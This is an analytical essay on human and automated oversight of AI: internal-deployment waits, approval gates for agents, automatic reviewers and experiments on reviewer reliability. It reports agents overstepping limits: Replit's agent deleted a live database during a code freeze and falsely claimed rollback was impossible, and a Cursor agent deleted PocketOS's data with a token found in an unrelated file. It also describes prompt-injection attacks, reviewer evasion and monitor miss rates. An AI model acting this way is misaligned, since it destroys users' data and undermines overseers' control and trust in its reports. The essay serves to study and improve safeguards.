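METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that, even before release, a developer's staff could misuse a model, a misaligned model could do harm inside the company, and the stored weights could be stolen. It therefore recommends that developers disclose how they decide whether to build larger models and how they limit the risks of internal use, and that they protect whistleblowers so that the public can trust these disclosures.

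Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to be greatest inside the major AI companies, where a widely used model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge their safety. It adds that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. Requiring approval before public release offers little protection against such sabotage, because the reviewers might be relying on evidence that the model had already tampered with.

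Anthropic's published rules for internal use mostly concern what it reports afterwards. If it determines that a model already in use by its staff poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must also consider whether decisions to use such models still appear reasonable. A model may still be reviewed before staff use it, because the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. But OpenAI explicitly requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees.

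Anthropic sometimes refuses at this stage. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that in November Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring. The word "full" suggests that some employees may already have been using the model.

### A fixed wait

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 November, proposes a law that would require a wait before internal use of every new frontier model. The wait would apply to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from a checkpoint's exact weights. For at least X days afterwards, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise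 to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only when many copies of a model work together, take longer to find in more capable models.

Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered also blocking the next checkpoint but rejected this because developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better training methods would accumulate unused, allowing a sudden jump in capability once training resumed. The wait would apply only to a model that exceeded a minimum level of capability and was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

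annawang also includes a waiver for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage, for instance, and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor may release that single checkpoint for that single purpose. The legislature or a standards body must then confirm or revoke the permission. This is much tighter than the Pentagon's open-ended waiver for autonomous weapons.

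We can estimate how much waiting to use a new model would delay research. Suppose the new model lets a team work *s* times as fast as the old one. If the team has to keep using the old model for W days, it finishes the same work W(1 − 1/*s*) days later than it otherwise would. With a model that makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays the work by about 2.3 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. With a model that doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The same wait therefore delays research more when the new model is a bigger improvement, and probably more dangerous.

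The wait has other drawbacks. Safety researchers could test the new model but not use it for the rest of their work. A repaired version of a flawed model has a different hash, so under a strict rule it would need a new wait, and staff would keep using the flawed one in the meantime. annawang mentions the option of counting the wait from a sufficiently similar earlier checkpoint. That would avoid some needless delay, but somebody would have to decide which checkpoints are similar enough.

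Testing can also do harm. In July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The proposed rule would not have prevented those breaches, because it would allow testing from the first day. The developer would still need a secure place to run the tests.

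The greater weakness is that annawang's rule, on its own, requires a wait but nobody's approval at the end of it. A developer that found a serious problem on the ninth day could still deploy the model on the eleventh. American drug law had a similar weakness before 1962, although officials could at least object. A regulator could correct the rule by allowing internal use only after the wait had ended and an independent reviewer had approved the test results.

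Anthropic announced a narrower wait on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to develop later ones, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Amodei presents this as a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Unlike annawang's rule, the wait lets staff use the model for other work immediately, so it protects less against misuse or sabotage elsewhere in the company.

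Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UA.News. Anthropic's voluntary period is between about a sixth and a quarter as long. The difference makes some sense given his view of competition, since a law would slow Anthropic's American rivals equally. But Chinese developers would not have to wait. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a 45-day delay with each new generation could use up a six-month lead in about four generations.

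### The six-week delay in pretraining

In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is an unusually early point to refuse, before there are any weights to steal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. But he thinks developers now need to go slowly enough to manage the risks, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

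Amodei said that no safety incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If so, the delay differs from OpenAI's September pause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is using the delay to move more than 100 others. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

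That work matters more than the length of the delay. Even if only a small share of the 18,000 issues were serious, those were worth fixing before the company created more valuable weights.

Six weeks is also long enough to set Anthropic back noticeably. If it were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would lose almost half its lead. The company is continuing research on a smaller scale, which reduces the loss. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models, and Amodei called the delays to internal and commercial launches costly.

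Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and investors seem not to have minded the pause, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced. One day's trading can't show why they rose, and shareholders might react differently to a year-long pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. The company may therefore have wanted to repair its reputation as well as reduce risks.

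The delay also complicates Anthropic's argument against promising to pause. It shows that the company could stop for six weeks without waiting for everyone else, but not that it could stop for as long as its safeguards might require. Anthropic could account for that difference by making a pledge with a time limit. For example, it could promise to delay any pretraining run for up to two months if an independent reviewer found a serious gap in its security, and remain free to decide what to do after that.

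For now, Anthropic will start its next run in January unless it is dissatisfied with its own progress. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step if they found the risk unacceptable. Anthropic's run would then need approval from someone Amodei could not replace.

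## Human approval before an AI agent takes an irreversible action

Whoever approves a model for release can't know everything users will later ask it to do. Once a company connects the model to its systems as an agent, the model may run hundreds of commands a day, any of which could permanently destroy data. Developers therefore also require human approval for individual actions. The person approving them often has seconds to decide and may face nearly the same question dozens of times a day.

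### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code and ran the commands. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

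Lemkin gave the agent clear instructions, with eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count, but nothing in Replit's software enforced them. The app used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent could change it directly.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway and recovered the data. The deletion was therefore reversible, but the agent's false statement nearly made it permanent. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. A language model produces an explanation like this the same way it produces any other text, so the claim is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command.

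Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began giving each app separate development and live databases, and by default the agent could reach only the development database. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation on backups, and started work on a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking changes. Separating the databases was the most valuable measure because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

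### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted both with one request to Railway, the company that hosted them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

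In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, explains that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token, which works like a password, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent's instructions told it not to guess, and not to run irreversible git commands unless the user asked. Git is a system for tracking versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a volume.

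Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but Railway deleted the volume immediately if the request came through the API, the interface that programs use. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

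Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The agent had found a token that gave it access to the whole account. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a gate

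Both companies had told their agents in writing what not to do. A prompt makes some actions less likely, but the agent can still take them. If an agent obeyed an instruction 99.9% of the time and had 1,000 occasions to break it, the chance of at least one violation would be about 63%.

A prompt lacks enforcement under the five conditions. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program enforces the permission rules whatever the model tries.

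Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a general version of this arrangement. A separate component decides on each request based on who is asking, what they want to do, what it would affect and the circumstances. It can also attach a duty to its decision, such as getting a person's approval first. Raghav and colleagues work for a company in this business, SuperAgentX AI, but companies were keeping decisions about access separate from the programs that request it long before AI agents existed.

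Where the rule applies also matters. A rule in PocketOS's coding tool that forbade Railway's own delete command would probably not have prevented this deletion, because the agent sent its request straight to the API with a general-purpose program. A narrower token would have stopped it, and so would a confirmation step at Railway that the agent could not complete.

### Deny rules, allow rules and a person

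An approval gate checks each action before the agent takes it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe three steps:

1. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally.
2. Allow rules let low-risk actions through without a question.
3. A person decides on everything that neither set of rules covers.

To write the rules, a developer sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Reading a file changes nothing, so it can go on the allow list, while erasing the only copy of a customer database belongs on the deny list. A person reviews the cases in between, such as a large change that would take some effort to reverse. If the categories are too coarse, the gate will block safe actions, and if they are too fine, the rules become hard to maintain.

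Many products also have ask rules, which name actions that always need a person's approval. Whether the person is asked can depend on the order in which the program checks its rules. Suppose a developer allows all git commands but wants to be asked before any command that publishes code. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so the broad permission would apply first and the agent would publish the code without asking. Claude Code, from Anthropic, uses the order deny, ask, allow, so the developer would be asked. According to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex applies the strictest matching rule, so the developer would be asked there too.

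For irreversible actions, strict orders for applying permission rules are better because a careless permission can't override a specific rule that requires the agent to ask. They are also less convenient. In Claude Code, for example, someone who denies all commands to Amazon's cloud service can't then allow a harmless one.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before using an outside tool for an action that the tool labels as destructive, even if the tool also labels it as read-only. This is a sensible way to handle contradictory labels, but it offers no protection if the tool's maker left out the destructive label.

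### Making the refusal hold

If nobody answers an approval request in time, the gate should record a refusal, and the agent should turn to other work or stop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related rule. In auto mode, an automatic reviewer handles most approval requests instead of the user. After the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the run if it is running unattended.

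Waiting for human approval can delay an agent's work for hours. Nuro, a self-driving company, has research agents that work overnight and return finished code by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If one of them asked a question at 2 a.m. and nobody answered, the night could be wasted. For an irreversible action, losing a night is usually a smaller risk than acting without approval, but companies will be tempted to treat silence as consent, as American drug law did until 1962.

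An approval should cover one exact action. The gate can store the command and its target when the person approves them, and require a new approval if the agent changes either. Otherwise the agent can use the approval for an action the person didn't approve. Anthropic found that when its automatic reviewer let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

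Approvals should also expire, because the facts can change after someone gives approval. For example, a person might approve deleting a backup when another copy exists, but that backup may be the only copy left by the time the agent acts.

To decide well, the person has to see what will change and how to undo it. The raw command often doesn't show this. PocketOS's agent identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", so a reviewer who saw only the command could not have known that the volume held live data. Railway's dashboard has a better method, which Abdelwahab calls staged changes. It collects the proposed changes, shows the user how the system would differ, and applies nothing until the user confirms. Information about undoing an action should come from the system that stores the data rather than from the agent, because Replit's agent got this information wrong.

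The approval must also come through a channel that the agent can't use, so that it can't grant its own permission. Crane suggested that Railway ask for confirmation by text message or email, or make the user type the volume's name. But an agent can type a name, and one with access to the inbox can answer an email.

Claude Code also blocks some other ways an agent could get around approval. The automatic reviewer's standard rules block an agent that tries to edit its own permission settings. The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so the agent can't win approval by arguing for it. Users can attach a script that checks each action first, but according to Anthropic, the program still applies the deny and ask rules to anything the script approves.

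### Freeing disk space

Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on a nearly full disk. The company allows the agent to read and list files, forbids it to touch backups, and has a person decide on every other action. The agent proposes to list the largest files, move an old project folder to a bin from which it can be recovered, and erase a backup. Later, it proposes to empty the bin.

| Proposed action | Rule | What the gate does | If nobody answers |
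|---|---|---|---|
| List the largest files | Allow | Lets the agent do it at once | No answer needed |
| Move the folder to the bin | None, so a person decides | Shows the folder's size, contents and last use, and how to restore it | The folder stays where it is |
| Erase the backup | Deny | Refuses without asking anyone | The backup stays |
| Empty the bin | None, so a person decides | Asks again and warns that this is permanent | The bin stays full |

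The last row is there because moving a folder to a bin on the same disk frees no space. The agent must empty the bin to finish its task, and the approval for the move, which was easy to undo, does not cover that. If the gate had accepted a general yes to "clean up the old project", the person would have approved a permanent deletion without seeing it.

The deny rule blocks the agent from deleting the backup without asking anyone for approval, so a tired reviewer cannot approve the deletion by habit. A person who wants the backup gone can check that another copy exists and then delete the backup themselves. The rule could still fail if the agent wrote a program to delete the backup and the gate checked only the command that started the program. The storage system should therefore also reject deletion requests made with the agent's credentials.

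Refusing is also risky here, because the company's service may crash if the disk fills up overnight while the agent waits. The company could prepare by allowing the agent in advance to move temporary files to a second disk, which frees space and is easy to reverse.

### Approval fatigue

People who get too many approval requests stop reading them. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

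A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of the proposed commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. That suggests people do object when they have something substantial to read, but they may also reject a plan only because they want a different design.

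Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid software testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding their own data might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

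Users' settings also suggest that they tire of approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, so prompting too often can leave a company with no approval step.

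### Narrower boundaries

One way to reduce approval requests is to limit what the agent can reach. An agent in a sandbox, with its own files and little or no network access, can do most of its work without endangering anything outside. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who get too many requests to adjust the sandbox's limits first, instead of teaching a reviewer to approve the requests. For example, they can let the agent write to one more folder or run one specific testing command.

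Sandboxing is the best way to deal with routine prompts because it keeps the protection without asking the user each time. But a sandbox takes work to maintain, and the agent often needs to leave it to do anything useful, such as updating a live website. Developers in a hurry may then allow much more access than the task requires, as PocketOS unintentionally did with its token.

### Automatic reviewers

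Anthropic and OpenAI have also handed many approvals to other AI models. In Codex, a separate agent can review requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes for permission to visit an ordinary website. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit files in its own project without review, because developers can usually undo such edits. Most other actions go to the automatic reviewer, where a quick filter blocks anything suspicious and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter blocked.

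In Anthropic's tests, the quick filter alone stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. With the slower check added, the system stopped only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones. The 17% figure comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic's choice suits actions that are easy to reverse, since constant false alarms would lead users to turn the reviewer off. For irreversible actions, the stricter filter is better when mistaken approvals are weighed against mistaken refusals. Anthropic could keep both advantages if, whenever the filter blocks an irreversible action, a person decides whether to allow it instead of the slower check.

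The automatic reviewer did much better than the paid testers on the same dangerous commands, stopping 937 of 1,053, or 89%. Adding a person who looks at the same short prompt helps very little. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, an increase of less than one percentage point. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

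Automatic reviewers also have to resist deliberate attacks. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks that got past the reviewer fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the reviewer. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the rates don't show how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use.

An automatic reviewer can block an agent's actions, but it does not guarantee that a human can refuse them. No person sees the actions it approves, and when it blocks one, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. That helps if the other way is safer, but less so if it is only harder to recognise as dangerous. Anthropic limits this risk with what it calls hard denies. For example, the reviewer is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has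 to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Making actions reversible

Railway's 48-hour delay works even if the agent, the automatic reviewer and the person all make a mistake. It requires two more days of storage, and users who meant to delete something lose very little. Where a delay like this is possible, it will often do more good than another approval prompt.

The protection has to cover every route to the same action. Railway already had it in the dashboard, but it did not help PocketOS because the agent used the API. The agent also must not be able to end the waiting period early, and somebody has to notice the mistake before the period ends. A company that deletes an archive it opens once a year may discover the loss long after the 48 hours are over.

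Some actions can't be undone. A company can't take back a password that its agent has published, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover within minutes. The system can hold such an action before carrying it out, but that helps only if someone reviews the action in the meantime.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its own test, however, even fresh testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands, which suggests that an ordinary permission prompt is a poor way to conduct that review. The few irreversible actions that remain need a review that looks different from a routine prompt, spells out the effects, and gives users enough time to check them.

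## Experiments on whether human reviewers refuse when they should

Anthropic's testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. In other experiments, people have stopped up to three quarters of bad requests, and the share they stop depends heavily on what they see before they answer. Psychologists began measuring such errors in simulated cockpits decades before anyone had to approve an AI agent's actions.

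### Automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine without checking it, leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on the machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with a computer that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer sometimes wasn't. Skitka reported the results to NASA in *Automation*. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the computer also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions, so they refused only about a third.

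Across all 100 events, though, the students with the computer did slightly better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84. Whether the computer made flying safer would depend on how much damage the new errors could do, which an organisation would miss if it checked only the average.

Professional pilots make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that in another simulation nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Afterwards, the same pilots said such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

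Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

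*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, too few to show that false findings don't influence experts. But both experiments suggest choosing reviewers who could do the assessment without the machine.

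### Approving what an AI agent does

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

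One group approved or denied every action, taking about eight seconds on each, and approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all the overreaching ones, to the participants. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. The third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. When the assistant then asked them about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

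Part of that increase comes from selection, because the people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and would not see the request. But the third group also stopped less overreach in total, about 40% compared with 60% in the first group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They felt no less in control than the others.

This result is less convincing because Yan stopped randomly assigning people to groups partway through recruitment, and because the overreach was mild enough that someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may simply have wanted it.

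*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used clearer violations. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

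Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, on one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
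| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers with the fuller screens approved far fewer unsafe requests, but they also refused some additional safe ones. The benefit of the summary is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps. The last two groups each approved seven of 30 of these.

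Reviewers also miss errors in AI judgements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors, but only 29% of the two-point errors.

The reviewers in these last two experiments were four to six times as likely to stop a bad item as a good one, well above the ratio of 1.62 that made a reviewer worthwhile in the release example. But every group stopped fewer than 80% of the bad items, and even 80% was too low when the possible loss was 2,000.

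Hossain and colleagues' volunteers may have been unusually alert, because half of the requests they reviewed were malicious. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in an ordinary coding session and did much worse. Yet Yan's second group, for whom seven in ten requests were overreach, refused no more of the overreach than the group for whom the figure was seven in 18. The frequency of bad requests therefore probably explains only part of the difference between Hossain's volunteers and Anthropic's testers.

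### When people make a good system worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. It measures differences in performance in standard deviations, written *g*. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) for decisions between fixed options, which is the kind a reviewer makes.

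When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, AI alone spotted 73% of fake hotel reviews correctly, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

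Later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the 2024 analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a new analysis of generative AI, again found a gain over people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results) and a loss against the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, from 171). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

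If this pattern continues, adding a human reviewer will lower the average accuracy of more systems as AI improves. That is a good reason to remove people from routine, reversible decisions, but a weaker reason to remove them from irreversible ones, because average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. For example, a reviewer who wrongly blocks five harmless deletions but stops one disastrous one makes the system much safer, even though its accuracy falls.

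### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote his claim that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". If he is right, these rules leave an algorithm's faults uncorrected and give the government a defence for using it. Green wants institutional oversight to replace individual reviewers as the main safeguard.

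IBM's Watson for Oncology was a system that recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect, and its providers relied on doctors to catch such errors. Many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it. Relying on them as a safeguard made it easier to put a faulty product into use.

One reply to Green is that organisations give reviewers an impossible job and then blame them for failing. EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions behind such jobs. Two are that the technology will stay within the conditions it was designed for and that it will hand over control in unusual cases. Seven concern how people and machines work together, including that automation does not influence human judgement, that reviewers have the authority and the means to override, and that explanations improve oversight. The last three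 are that reviewers know what to do, can do it, and have the right intentions.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a better-designed role for human reviewers. In its example of software that assesses job applicants, one person can ignore the software's evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Others look for patterns across many cases and can switch the evaluation off. This arrangement doesn't rely on one tired person noticing everything, but it is a framework and has no results yet.

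The experiments give each side some support. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the barest screen to the fullest, so design matters. But reviewers using the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe cases. A better screen also can't correct a reviewer's incentives. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

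Green's conclusion about the burden of proof holds even if the reply is right. An organisation that justifies a risky system by citing its human reviewers should show how many bad outputs those reviewers stop. EDPS takes a similar position from Laux (2023), whose proposal for "institutionalised distrust" includes publishing tests of how well the oversight works.

### Remedies and their effects

Skitka's group also tested some remedies, with 48 students flying alone and 48 pairs. Errors were unaffected by adding the word "Verify" to every computer instruction, telling the students beforehand that they must verify, or giving the pilot a second crew member.

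Training students about the two errors and how to avoid them did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, a fall of about three quarters of a standard deviation. But the trained students still followed 43% of the false instructions, and nothing reduced omission errors.

The result for pairs is a reason not to assume that two reviewers are twice as good as one. But the experiment did not test giving each reviewer a veto, because only the pilot could respond to events and the co-pilot was busy with multiplication problems. EDPS recommends that two people assess a serious case separately, before either knows the other's answer. That should make their mistakes more independent, but the cockpit experiment did not test separate assessment.

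Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that interfaces that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI. Recording a judgement first suits a mammogram, which a doctor can read unaided. It is harder with an agent's command, because the reviewer has nothing to judge until the agent proposes something. Yan's third group recorded general preferences in advance and approved more overreach. However, their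 "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered, so an advance judgement seems to help if it is binding.

Airport security software tests screeners on the job by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times, then telling the screeners whether they caught them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes testing people who review AI outputs the same way, by mixing known bad outputs in with the ones they are asked to approve. It does not report whether this makes reviewers more careful. Even if it doesn't, the tests would provide the catch rate that Green's critics need. The gate must stop a planted action from running if the reviewer approves it.

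*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends a maximum number of reviews per person. The decline in refusals over Anthropic's sessions is a reason to try this, but Yan's results suggest that fewer requests are not enough, since the second group saw ten requests instead of 18 and did no better. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers took longer on the screens where they made fewer mistakes, but those screens also showed more information. None of these experiments compared groups that had the same information but different amounts of time.

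*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Under the Pentagon's counter-drone memo, only those who refuse must explain their decision. Requiring reasons for both would at least remove the incentive to approve just to avoid writing an explanation, although a reviewer could soon learn to paste the same sentence every time.

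Giving reviewers more explanation does not reliably improve their decisions. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected performance. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but other differences between the studies could account for that. EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong AI advice with a simple explanation led to worse choices. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested displays of an agent's work on 12 employees of a technology company. Hossain and colleagues report that the design that helped people find errors faster also gave them more false confidence.

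The largest effect in these experiments came from an automated monitor rather than human review. Hossain and colleagues' monitor traced where each file's contents had come from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions. For one agent, it cut the number of unsafe actions carried out in 120 malicious runs from 52 to six, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. When the monitor's records were incomplete, the agent completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks. A monitor like this could handle violations that a program can define, leaving reviewers more time for the rest.

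### Rare decisions by committees

Most of these experiments tested one person making a series of quick decisions with little at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that research on oversight consists mainly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. None of the experiments had a committee spend days deciding whether to release a model, using evidence from colleagues who wanted it released.

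Such a committee might do better than a lone reviewer because it has more time, handles fewer requests, and can commission tests. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events when oversight matters most, because supervising a machine erodes the skills the job requires.

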